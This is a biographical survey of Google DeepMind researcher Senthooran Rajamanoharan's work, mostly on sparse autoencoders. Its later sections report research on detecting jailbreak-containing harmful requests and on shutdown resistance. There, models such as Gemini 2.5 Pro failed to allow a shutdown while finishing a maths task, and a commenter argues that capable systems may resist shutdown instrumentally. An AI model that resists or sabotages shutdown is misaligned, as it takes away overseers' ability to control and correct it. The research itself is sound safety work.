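# Senthooran Rajamanoharan: career and research at Google DeepMind

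## Early research and the route to DeepMind, 2006 to 2023

Senthooran (Sen) Rajamanoharan is a researcher on Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads. Rajamanoharan is best known for two sparse autoencoder designs from 2024, Gated and JumpReLU. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also supervise fellows in MATS, a research training programme in AI safety.

The team works on mechanistic interpretability, which explains what a neural network does by studying its internal computations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Researchers can read every activation exactly, but working out what they mean is hard because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and the representation of one idea is often spread over many neurons.

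A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent and is either active or zero on a given input. When training goes well, many latents correspond to something a person can recognise, such as text about basketball, and a researcher can describe the model's state by listing the few that are active. A probe, by contrast, is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property, which the researcher has to choose in advance.

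According to MATS's page on Neel Nanda, his team uses the internals of models to understand them better and make them safer, for example by detecting deception or monitoring deployed systems for harmful behaviour. The team is called the "mechanistic interpretability team" on that page and the "Language Model Interpretability team" on MATS's page on Arthur Conmy, another member.

### Active estimation, 2006 and 2008

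The oldest publications on dblp's page *Senthooran Rajamanoharan*, part of a public bibliography of computer science, are two control engineering papers written with Lars Blackmore and Brian Williams. The page gives no affiliation. The name is unusual, so the control engineer and the DeepMind researcher are likely the same person, but no other evidence of this has been found.

Blackmore, Rajamanoharan and Williams presented *Active Estimation for Switching Linear Dynamic Systems* at an IEEE control conference in San Diego in 2006. Their 2008 journal paper, *Active Estimation for Jump Markov Linear Systems*, described a way to detect faults in a machine by deliberately probing it. Blackmore's 2007 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Robust Execution for Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, supervised by Williams, gave full derivations of the method and test results, which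 may not exactly match those in the journal paper.

Suppose, for example, that a sensor or control surface fails on an aircraft in flight and no alarm goes off. The flight computer must infer from noisy readings alone that the aircraft has moved from its normal mode into a faulty one. A jump Markov linear system is a mathematical model of this situation. Within each mode, the aircraft's next state is a linear function of its present state and the control input, plus random noise. The mode jumps at random among a few possibilities, with fixed probabilities.

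To track such a system perfectly, an estimator would have to weigh every sequence of modes the system might have gone through. With four modes there are 4^h sequences over h time steps, so practical estimators keep only the K most probable. Sometimes they discard the true sequence, and the estimate then usually drifts from the system's actual state. A controller relying on that estimate may issue unsafe commands.

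Blackmore and colleagues proposed choosing control inputs that make the readings as informative as possible. In level flight, a failed elevator (the tail surface that pitches the aircraft up or down) can look much like a working one, but the two are easier to tell apart when the elevator is supposed to be moving.

The derivation in the thesis begins with a simpler case, in which the system has one fixed mode and the task is to identify it. Each candidate model i has a prior probability Pᵢ and predicts a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of readings with mean μᵢ and covariance Sᵢ. The best possible rule picks the model that is most probable given the readings. Even that rule makes mistakes when the predicted distributions overlap, and its probability of error is an integral that has no closed form in general. Blackmore therefore minimises an upper bound on it:

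P(error) ≤ the sum, over all pairs i < j, of √(PᵢPⱼ) · e^(−kᵢⱼ)

where kᵢⱼ = ¼ (μⱼ − μᵢ)ᵀ (Sᵢ + Sⱼ)⁻¹ (μⱼ − μᵢ) + a term that depends only on Sᵢ and Sⱼ.

The bound comes from splitting the total error into contributions from pairs of models. Each pair contributes at most the integral of whichever of its two weighted densities is smaller at each point. The smaller of two positive numbers a and b never exceeds √(ab), and replacing the smaller density with this square root gives an integral that can be solved exactly for Gaussian distributions. For two models, this result was already known as the Bhattacharyya bound, and the thesis extends it to any number of models.

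The bound is useful for design because the control inputs change the means μ but not the covariances S. Shrinking the bound therefore means increasing the differences between the models' predicted readings, relative to the noise. A standard optimisation routine can do this within hard limits on the elevator angle and the expected flight path, so the aircraft continues its task during the test.

For a system that switches modes, each whole sequence of modes takes the place of a model. An estimator that keeps K sequences is no more likely to discard the true one than to rank it below first place, so the same bound applies. Because the number of pairs is now enormous, Blackmore calculates the terms for only the most probable sequences and replaces each remaining term with the constant √(PᵢPⱼ). This is valid only if e^(−kᵢⱼ) never exceeds 1, which depends on an inequality between determinants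 of covariance matrices.

Blackmore credits the proof of that inequality to Rajamanoharan in a footnote. The proof is a small piece of the whole, but it is the only part of this early work that can be tied to Rajamanoharan individually. Its central step shows that |A + B| ≥ |A| + |B| for any two symmetric positive-definite matrices, where the bars denote determinants. In coordinates where A is diagonal, the determinant of the sum expands into |A|, |B| and other terms, each the product of diagonal entries of A and the determinant of a smaller block of B. These other terms are all positive, so the inequality holds. Blackmore then combines this result with the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means.

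The aircraft test was a simulation with four candidate conditions: no fault, a failed pitch-rate sensor, a failed vertical-velocity sensor, and a failed elevator actuator. In the first set of trials the condition stayed the same throughout.

| Control input | Task | Probability of picking the wrong condition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised to tell faults apart | Stay between 98 and 102 metres | 0.0003 |
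| Manoeuvre pilots typically use to identify an aircraft's dynamics | Identification only | 0.0269 |
| Level flight plus a small random signal | Hold altitude near 100 metres | 0.3455 (average) |
| Optimised to tell faults apart | Climb from 100 to 120 metres | 0.0006 |
| Least fuel | Climb from 100 to 120 metres | 0.1914 |

These gaps are very large, but some baselines are weaker than others. The small random signal could move the elevator by at most 0.01 radians, against 0.25 for the optimised input, and the least-fuel climb was not designed to find faults. The pilots' manoeuvre is the fairest comparison because it used the same elevator limits as the optimised input, and its error rate was still about ninety times higher.

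The gain was smaller when the simulated aircraft could switch modes in flight, the case named in the journal paper's title. Compared with the least-fuel climb, the optimised input cut the probability of losing the true sequence from 0.0970 to 0.0570, and the probability of naming the wrong sequence as most likely from 0.3040 to 0.1540. Computing that input took 269.7 seconds, which is slow for use in flight. The bound is also loose, and becomes looser as the number of models increases. Blackmore has no proof that lowering the bound lowers the true error, only simulations in which both fell.

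After the 2008 paper, dblp lists nothing under Rajamanoharan's name until 2024. A catalogue record of the journal paper gives one institution, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, but does not link it to any one of the three authors. No public account has turned up of Rajamanoharan's degrees, any employer before DeepMind, or when and how Rajamanoharan joined DeepMind.

### Fact Finding, 2023

The earliest traceable work with Nanda's team is a series of five posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers. dblp does not list the series. Nanda, Rajamanoharan, János Kramár and Rohin Shah began publishing it, under the title *Fact Finding*, on 23 December 2023. The second post, with Rajamanoharan as first author, describes the work as an investigation by the Google DeepMind mechanistic interpretability team. Nanda led the research. Rajamanoharan was a core contributor to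 the technical work and writing throughout, and led the experiments on toy models.

The researchers wanted to understand superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. Earlier research had mostly traced computations that ran through a handful of components, and was little help when thousands of neurons each contributed a little. Facts looked like a good place to study superposition because there are always more of them to learn, so training strongly favors storing them compactly.

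They chose Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and a narrow task. The model had to supply the next word after a prompt such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The test set covered 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone determines the sport, so the model has to combine the two names somewhere and look up the answer.

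The team located where this happens by removing parts of the model one at a time to find which ones the task didn't require, which left a much simpler circuit. For a two-token name, the first two attention layers, which move information between tokens, combine the first name and surname at the surname token. Five multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token position separately, then turn the combined name into a representation of the athlete. A probe can then read the sport directly from the activations, and attention heads in later layers carry it to the end of the prompt. With a simple classifier attached, the five MLP layers alone recalled the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes.

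The team mainly wanted to explain how those five layers do the lookup, but mostly failed. One simple hypothesis was that individual neurons detect a full name and output the sport in a single step. To test it, the team measured how much more strongly each neuron responded to "Michael Jordan" than its responses to names like "Keith Jordan" and "Michael Smith" would predict. The neurons that contributed to the answer were already receiving input that depended on the combination of first and last name, so earlier neurons must have done part of the combining.

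Nanda and colleagues tested a second idea, which they called "hash and lookup". It held that the earlier MLP layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code, which the later layers match to a sport. If that were strictly true, a probe for the sport should do no better than chance in the earlier layers, but its accuracy rose steadily through them. They were confident that the strict version was false. They suspected there was some truth in a weaker version, but found it very hard to prove or rule out.

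They suggested that this was difficult because there may be little to find. The fact that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help predict that George Brett plays baseball, so the network has to store the two facts separately. When a task has a general rule, researchers can hope to find the rule's intermediate steps in the activations, but memorisation has no such steps. There is also no particular reason for training to produce a tidy arrangement rather than a messy one that works equally well.

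Rajamanoharan used toy models to check this under cleaner conditions. They were networks of one or two MLP layers that memorised random labels for pairs of integers, so the researchers had all the data and could generate more as needed. These networks were no easier to interpret. This result would be the strongest support for the argument, since it avoids the complications of a real language model, but readers cannot examine it because the post on memorisation includes the reasoning without the experiments. Nanda and colleagues told one commenter privately that they had omitted the experiments because the results were uniformly negative.

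The evidence from Pythia is also limited. The 1,500 facts were all of one kind, and they were too few to pin down what the neurons were doing across five layers of roughly 10,000 neurons each. The researchers stopped after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work by one person. They had a growing sense that the lookup might be impossible to interpret, but did not claim to have shown this. Nanda later called the results fairly negative and said that the project had taken much longer than it should have, though he still rated the conclusion as useful.

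They took the failure as evidence against the goal of reverse-engineering an entire model, but not against more selective work. They advised other researchers to treat the early layers as a black box that turns a name into a set of readable facts, and to study how later layers represent and use those facts. They recommended probes and SAEs for studying the representations, though they had not tried SAEs themselves. They doubted that SAEs would have made this project succeed, because SAEs help show what a layer's activations represent, but not how the layer's weights compute them.

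## Designing better sparse autoencoders, 2024

The team soon began working on the SAEs it had recommended at the end of *Fact Finding*. In April 2024 Google DeepMind said the team's two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and do more basic research on them. Rajamanoharan worked on how to design and train SAEs. The Gated SAE came out that month and the JumpReLU SAE in July. In August the team released Gemma Scope, a large public collection of JumpReLU SAEs.

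### The standard SAE and shrinkage

Both designs modify a version that researchers at Anthropic described in 2023. Its input, x, is a vector of a language model's activations at one place in the network, such as the output of a layer. An encoder turns x into a long list of latent activations, f, and a decoder turns f into an approximation of x, written x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

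ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, which turns the corresponding latents off. There are many more latents than entries in x. The decoder scales each latent's direction, a column of W_dec, by that latent's activation, and b_dec is a constant offset.

Training adjusts the weights (W) and biases (b) to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The L1 norm, ‖f‖₁, is the sum of all the latent activations, and λ sets its weight. Researchers want a low L0, meaning few active latents, but L0 changes in whole steps and gradient descent needs a slope to follow. The L1 norm has a slope, so they use it instead. Each column of W_dec must also keep a length of 1. Otherwise training could halve every activation and double the length of every column, which would cut the penalty without reducing the number of active latents.

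The L1 penalty causes shrinkage, which means the SAE underestimates the values of its latents. For example, if an SAE has a single latent with a true value of 1, f is its estimate of that value, and λ = 1, then the loss is (1 − f)² + f. Its derivative, −2(1 − f) + 1, is zero at f = 1/2, so training settles on half the true value. The correct value, f = 1, gives a perfect reconstruction but a loss of 1, compared with 0.75 at f = 1/2. For a true value a, training gives a − λ/2 (or zero, if a is smaller than λ/2), so raising λ to get a sparser SAE also makes the underestimate worse.

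### The April 2024 progress update

In April the Google DeepMind team also published *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, a set of short pieces that did not meet its standard for a full paper. Rajamanoharan's name is on two of them.

The longer one is about dead latents, which almost never activate. A latent gets no gradient while it is off, so training cannot revive one that fires too rarely. The team usually dealt with this by resampling, periodically resetting dead latents' weights to fit inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. Anthropic had proposed an alternative called "ghost grads", an extra loss term that pulls dead latents towards the error left by the live ones.

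Rajamanoharan found that ghost grads usually did worse than resampling, and differentiated the extra term to see how it affected each dead latent. The fewer dead latents there were, the larger the update each one received. If a wide SAE had only one dead latent, that latent would get an update orders of magnitude larger than if a sizeable share had died, and there was no obvious reason why it should. Rajamanoharan fixed this by multiplying the term by the fraction of latents that are dead, for example by 0.1 when 10% are. This made ghost grads about as good as resampling, though not clearly better, on models ranging from a single layer to Pythia 2.8B, and resampling stayed the default.

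The other piece reported tests of several of Anthropic's suggested changes to SAE training. The team adopted only one, setting a momentum parameter of the Adam optimiser to zero. In Rajamanoharan's experiments this sometimes helped and never hurt.

Other members wrote the remaining pieces. Arthur Conmy and Nanda used SAEs to steer GPT-2 XL, an older language model, by adding a latent's direction to its activations. Steering with a single "anger" latent worked better than an existing method, but their results on weddings were mixed. Lewis Smith replaced the SAE's encoder with a search algorithm to judge the dictionary separately, and reported negative results from toy models. Tom Lieberum used Gemini Ultra, a Google language model, to write explanations of latents. János Kramár described software for reading and changing a model's activations as it runs.

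### Gated SAEs

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues traced shrinkage to the encoder's two jobs, deciding which latents are active and estimating how large each one is. The first job needs a penalty to keep the active latents sparse, but the penalty only distorts the size estimates. According to the paper's contribution statement, Rajamanoharan developed the design and its training method, inspired by discussions with Smith about shrinkage.

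A Gated SAE gives each job its own path:

gate: π = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

magnitude: m = ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

If a latent's entry in π is positive, its gate is open and its activation is its entry in m. Otherwise its activation is zero.

Two separate encoders would make the SAE about 50% larger, so the paths share most of their weights. Each latent's row in W_mag is its row in W_gate multiplied by a learned positive scaling factor. Both paths measure x along the same direction and differ only in scale and bias, which adds two parameters per latent. Performance fell slightly when the team gave the two paths fully separate weights.

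An open-or-shut gate gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so Rajamanoharan trained the gate through two extra terms that use the positive part of π:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(π)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π))‖²

The reconstruction error on the left trains the magnitudes, with no penalty on their size. The middle term pushes gates shut. The auxiliary term on the right counteracts this by requiring ReLU(π) to reconstruct x on its own, through a frozen copy of the decoder. Because the copy is frozen, this task cannot change the real dictionary. The values in ReLU(π) may still shrink, but this does little harm because the finished SAE uses only the sign of π. The extra decoding increases the compute needed for each training update by up to 50%.

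The team compared Gated SAEs with standard ones that had 50% more latents, so that both took the same amount of compute to train. They tested them on GELU-1L, a one-layer language model, and on five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Gemma-7B, one of Google's open models. In the two larger models, they trained SAEs on the outputs of attention and MLP layers and on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured reconstruction fidelity by replacing the real activations with the SAE's output and checking how well the model predicted text. A score of 100% means the model did as well as with the real activations, and 0% means it did as badly as with the activations set to zero.

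Gated SAEs had better fidelity than standard SAEs at a given L0 on GELU-1L and at every site the team tested in Pythia. In Gemma-7B they did better at all but one of the MLP and residual-stream sites. At many sites they needed about half as many active latents for the same fidelity. In the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, for example, a standard SAE reached 97.15% fidelity with an L0 of 27.8, and a Gated SAE reached 97.14% with an L0 of 12.3. The standard SAE's reconstructions were about 12% too small overall, while the Gated SAE's were within 1% of the right size.

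Removing shrinkage explains only a small part of this gain. On GELU-1L, the team froze a standard SAE's directions and trained only a new scale and bias for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap, so the Gated SAE must also have learned better directions. The halved L0 may somewhat overstate the improvement. Standard SAEs tend to have many weakly active latents that raise L0 but add little to the reconstruction, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledged that pruning these with little compute might close some of the gap.

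A sparser SAE is only an improvement if people can still understand its latents. Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia and seven raters judged 192 from Gemma, without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. They scored each latent 2 if it was interpretable, 1 if it was maybe interpretable and 0 if it was not. Gated latents averaged 0.13 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and p = .060. The study did not settle which kind is more interpretable, but it found no sign that the Gated SAE's sparsity made its latents harder to understand.

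The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference, under the title *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. dblp lists the JumpReLU and Gemma Scope papers only as preprints.

### JumpReLU SAEs

A Gated encoder's two paths share weights, so it is mathematically equivalent to a single path with a threshold. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues trained this simpler form directly. The encoder computes a raw value for each latent, called its pre-activation. The JumpReLU function leaves this value unchanged if it is above the latent's own learned threshold, θ, and sets it to zero if it is below. Other researchers had already named the function in 2019, and Rajamanoharan contributed a way to train SAEs that use it.

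Suppose a latent represents basketball. On a text about cooking, its pre-activation is 0.3, which is noise from other latents with overlapping directions. On a text about basketball, it is 2.0, which is the correct size.

| Encoder | Cooking text (should be 0) | Basketball text (should be 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| ReLU with the bias lowered by 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| JumpReLU with θ = 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 |

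With plain ReLU, the noise counts as an active latent. Lowering the bias removes the noise but also subtracts 0.5 from the real signal. JumpReLU removes the noise and leaves the real signal unchanged, but its threshold has to lie between the two, because noise above 0.5 would still get through and a real signal below 0.5 would disappear.

The loss now penalises the number of active latents directly:

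loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

Here ‖f‖₀ is the number of active latents on one input, and L0 is its average over many inputs. The penalty adds λ to the loss for each active latent, whether its size is 0.6 or 6, so shrinking a latent doesn't lower the penalty while it stays active.

The hard part is learning θ. In the basketball example, moving θ from 0.50 to 0.51 changes neither output, so the loss on these two texts stays the same and its gradient is zero. The loss changes only when θ passes a pre-activation, and then it jumps. Averaged over all possible inputs, however, the loss changes smoothly. A small share of inputs have pre-activations between 0.50 and 0.51, and raising θ turns the latent off for exactly those inputs. The slope of the average loss is

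slope = (G − λ) · p(θ)

where p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, which measures how common borderline inputs are, and G is the average squared error that the latent removes on those inputs. If G is greater than λ, the latent is worth its cost and training lowers the threshold. If G is smaller, training raises it. A latent responding to noise usually makes the reconstruction worse, so noise pushes the threshold up.

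Training estimates this slope from a limited batch of inputs, using only those whose pre-activation falls within a narrow window around θ. Narrowing the window makes the estimate noisier because fewer inputs fall inside it, but widening it brings in inputs that are not close to θ. The team chose a width of 0.001, after scaling the model's activations to a standard size.

Rajamanoharan implemented this with straight-through estimators, an established technique for training through a step function. The SAE computes its output with the true step, but the gradient calculation replaces the step's slope, which is zero almost everywhere, with an artificial one. Rajamanoharan chose an artificial slope that is non-zero only inside the window. Rajamanoharan and colleagues proved that averaging these gradients over a batch gives exactly the window estimate of the true slope.

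Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU SAEs with Gated SAEs and with TopK SAEs, an OpenAI design that keeps only the K largest pre-activations on each input. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and was trained on activations from one of three sites in one of three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently reconstructed the activations better than Gated SAEs, and as well as or slightly better than TopK SAEs. They also took less compute to train because they don't need the Gated SAE's auxiliary term or TopK's partial sorting.

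Five raters gave 405 judgements and found the three kinds about equally interpretable. In an automated test, Gemini Flash wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict the latent's activations. JumpReLU latents scored slightly higher on average than Gated ones. The automated result is weak evidence because Gemini predicted activations on the same texts it had used to write the explanations, and even an untrained SAE with random weights scored above zero.

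JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and these latents tended to be harder to interpret. They made up under 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents. The team expected that changing the loss could lower their number, but suspected that this might also reduce JumpReLU's advantage over Gated SAEs.

The researchers called JumpReLU "a mild improvement" on existing methods, which is fair because the results were close to TopK's and came from one model. They mentioned similar preliminary results on Pythia but did not publish them. They cautioned that fidelity and interpretability ratings might both be poor indicators of whether an SAE is useful for practical tasks.

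According to the contribution statement, Rajamanoharan came up with the idea of training on the gradient of the average loss, worked out how to estimate that gradient, trained all the SAEs in the experiments and led the writing.

### Gemma Scope

Researchers need SAEs throughout a network to trace a computation from one layer to the next, but training them for every part of a modern model costs more than most people outside industry can afford. Earlier projects on larger models had usually covered only the residual stream at a single layer, often in a proprietary model.

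In *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for selected layers of the 27B model. At each layer of the two smaller models, they covered the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents, although many of these latents probably overlap. Most places in the network have several SAEs with different levels of sparsity, which brings the full count to more than 2,000. The SAEs range in size from about 16,000 latents to about a million. Anyone may use and adapt the weights, including commercially, under a Creative Commons licence that requires only attribution.

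The project took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The team saved about 20 pebibytes (over 22,000 terabytes) of activations to disk, because storing them was much cheaper than running Gemma again for each new SAE.

Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU because it had slightly better fidelity and lets the number of active latents vary from token to token, whereas TopK fixes that number. Rajamanoharan led the SAE training and contributed significantly to the writing.

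The team found that SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on the version tuned to follow instructions, so researchers can often use the same SAEs for both. Wider SAEs reconstructed activations better, but they sometimes split one latent into several narrower ones instead of finding new concepts. It was unclear whether this made them more or less useful.

SAE design has changed since these 2024 comparisons. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which Rajamanoharan co-authored, kept JumpReLU for SAEs on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, although the team had by then made SAE research a lower priority. It added a penalty that prevents latents from being active very frequently. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page also describes Matryoshka training, which makes smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one reconstruct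 the activations on their own. The page describes greater use of transcoders, which are related to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input.

### Division of labour

According to the contribution statements and acknowledgements in the three 2024 papers, Rajamanoharan's main collaborators did the following work.

| Collaborator | Gated SAEs | JumpReLU SAEs | Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
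| Arthur Conmy | Ran the main experiments and led the writing with Rajamanoharan; scaled the code to Gemma | Contributed to the training code | Led the release of code and weights; trained the transcoders and the SAEs for the instruction-tuned model |
| Tom Lieberum | Carried out the rating study; helped write the training code | Scaled up the training code; ran the evaluations and rating study | Led the report, the evaluations and the work to speed up training |
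| János Kramár | Designed and analysed the rating study; built most of the underlying software | Wrote much of the underlying software | Wrote Mishax, a tool that connected the team's code to the new Gemma models |
| Vikrant Varma | Designed the training code | Designed and wrote the training code with Lieberum | Designed and wrote the training code with Lieberum; helped speed it up |
| Lewis Smith | Discussed shrinkage with Rajamanoharan; tested the dictionaries with a different encoder | Checked the mathematics; contributed to the code | Wrote the tutorial; helped with the release and with speeding up training |
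| Rohin Shah | Gave leadership and advice; edited the paper | Sponsored and supported the project | Gave leadership and advice; edited the report |
| Neel Nanda | Gave leadership and advice; edited the paper; wrote a worked toy example | Gave leadership and advice; edited the paper | Wrote the list of open problems; coordinated the launch; gave leadership and advice |

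## From sparse autoencoders to practical safety questions, 2025 and 2026

Rajamanoharan and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that an SAE with good scores might not be useful in practice. Rajamanoharan then took part in two studies of that question, both published in early 2025, in which simpler methods did at least as well as SAEs. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority and turned to specific safety questions, such as why some models resist being shut down.

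### The sparse probing study

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Rajamanoharan and Nanda, tested whether SAEs improve probes. The two lead authors were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An ordinary probe uses every number in a model's activations, so it can pick up accidental patterns when training data are poor. The researchers hoped that a probe limited to a few meaningful latents would be less prone to this.

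They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each text they took Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token and passed them through SAEs from Gemma Scope. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a logistic regression on those. The baselines were five standard classifiers, ranging from logistic regression to a small neural network, trained on the raw activations.

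Kantamneni and colleagues simulated having to choose a method before seeing the test data. For each task, they picked the method that did best on separate validation data and recorded its test score, once with only the baselines available and once with SAE probes added. Trying many SAE probes and reporting the best test score would have overstated how well SAEs perform.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes did no better in the harder conditions where the researchers had expected them to help.

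| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Trained on as few as 2 examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | Made "yes" examples 5% to 95% of the data | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Label noise | Flipped up to half of the training labels | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | Tested 8 tasks on altered texts, for example in another language | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

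Irrelevant latents caused part of the trouble under distribution shift. A probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a latent for objects used in scientific experiments. When a language model ranked that probe's eight latents by relevance and the researchers kept only the top one, the probe did slightly better on the altered texts.

SAE probes also looked useful for finding mistakes and accidental patterns in the datasets, but simple baselines achieved similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers said that early results had repeatedly favoured SAEs until they found a strong baseline.

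### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Lewis Smith and Rajamanoharan, as equal first authors, and their colleagues reported DeepMind's own test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in a post titled *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The task was to detect harmful requests, including those containing a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's refusals.

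The training data combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. The team added four jailbreaks to the harmful requests. They created harmless prompts that look harmful by attaching instructions, such as to count the words in a request instead of answering it. The out-of-distribution test used different datasets, two new jailbreaks and new harmless instructions. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set 1,014 and the out-of-distribution test 3,850.

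Ordinary linear probes on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B were almost perfect, even on the new data. The best single SAE latent did worse. Probes using five or more latents were nearly perfect on data like the training set, but lost more accuracy on the new data than the linear probes did, although Smith and colleagues had predicted they would lose less.

The Gemma Scope SAEs had not been trained on the model's own chat replies, so the team fine-tuned them on chat data to check whether this explained the SAE probes' weaker results. The SAE probes improved, but the linear probes still did better. The comparison may also have been slightly unfair to SAEs, because the SAE probes had revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless datasets, such as prompts ending in brackets, which the team then removed. Without that cleaning, the linear probes might have learned the formatting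 and done worse on new data.

The team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority for the time being, partly because of its own experiment and partly because other groups had found that SAEs did poorly at steering models and removing knowledge from them. The few clear successes were mostly on narrow tasks. Smith and colleagues still considered SAEs useful for exploring unexplained behaviour and debugging datasets. They advised SAE researchers to spend less time improving the balance between sparsity and fidelity, and more time finding and fixing SAEs' basic limitations.

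Rajamanoharan also co-wrote DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) with 29 others, according to Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* page.

### SAEs as a tool for discovery

The strongest reply to these results is that probing is the wrong task for testing SAEs. If researchers already have labelled examples of harmful intent, they can train a classifier directly. An SAE needs no labels, so it could reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for.

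There is some evidence for this. Google DeepMind's team later cited work by Jiang and colleagues, who ran open models on the chat responses of several leading models, analysed the activations with SAEs, and found that Grok-4 was unusually cautious. Other researchers have used SAEs to uncover a goal deliberately hidden in a model.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, made a different objection in the comments on the March post. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, so the experiment provided little evidence about SAEs in particular. He thought interpretability was most valuable when researchers know what they want to remove from a model's reasoning but can't collect data that isolate it. He and his colleagues had used SAEs, without any gender labels, to stop a classifier from relying on gender. He acknowledged that this result was less impressive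 because deleting gendered words also worked well.

Team members replied that the size of the gap was still evidence against SAEs, because an SAE that had found the right concepts should at least have come close. They agreed that SAEs were promising for discovery, but thought it unclear whether SAEs were better than methods that take fewer resources and need no access to a model's internals.

The probing results do little to weaken the case for using SAEs for discovery, since neither study tested it directly. Later evidence, however, suggests that SAEs miss many features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features and reported that three recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE with that recovery rate could still suggest useful hypotheses, but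 researchers could not treat its dictionary as a complete list of a model's concepts.

### Shutdown resistance

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. In July 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined why models do this, mainly using Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Self Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*.

The model worked in a simulated terminal, where it ran a command to receive each maths problem. The third problem came with a warning that running the command again would shut the machine down. Obeying would prevent the model from following another of the user's instructions, which was to submit its answers.

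Rajamanoharan and Nanda read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. When Gemini had been told in advance to allow a shutdown but didn't comply, its reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. They then changed the instructions to see whether a clearer order of priorities would affect Gemini's behaviour.

| Situation | Runs in which Gemini complied immediately |
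|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown overrides every other instruction | 100% |
| Same, but also told that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three situations, over 500 runs each.

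Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except running the command immediately as non-compliance, including an attempt to submit the answers early, so the 7% figure does not necessarily mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. The rise from 84% to 100% has two possible causes, because the clearer instructions both set the priority and told the model to keep running the command. The model had sometimes accepted the shutdown by no longer issuing any commands.

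Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that this environment provides little evidence of a survival drive, though they did not rule one out. Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance without eliminating it. The two researchers found that Palisade's wording was less effective than their own in their environment too.

One commenter accepted the data but thought the explanation missed the danger. They argued that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a capable system may resist shutdown without valuing its own survival. Developers can forbid this in one prompt, the commenter wrote, but they can't list every harmful action that might help with a task. One author replied that a goal set by the prompt is much safer than one that persists across tasks, because developers can add a rule that overrides the prompted goal.

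That remedy depends on models following the rule reliably. Palisade's 2026 paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covered more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. It found that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message.

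### Pragmatic interpretability

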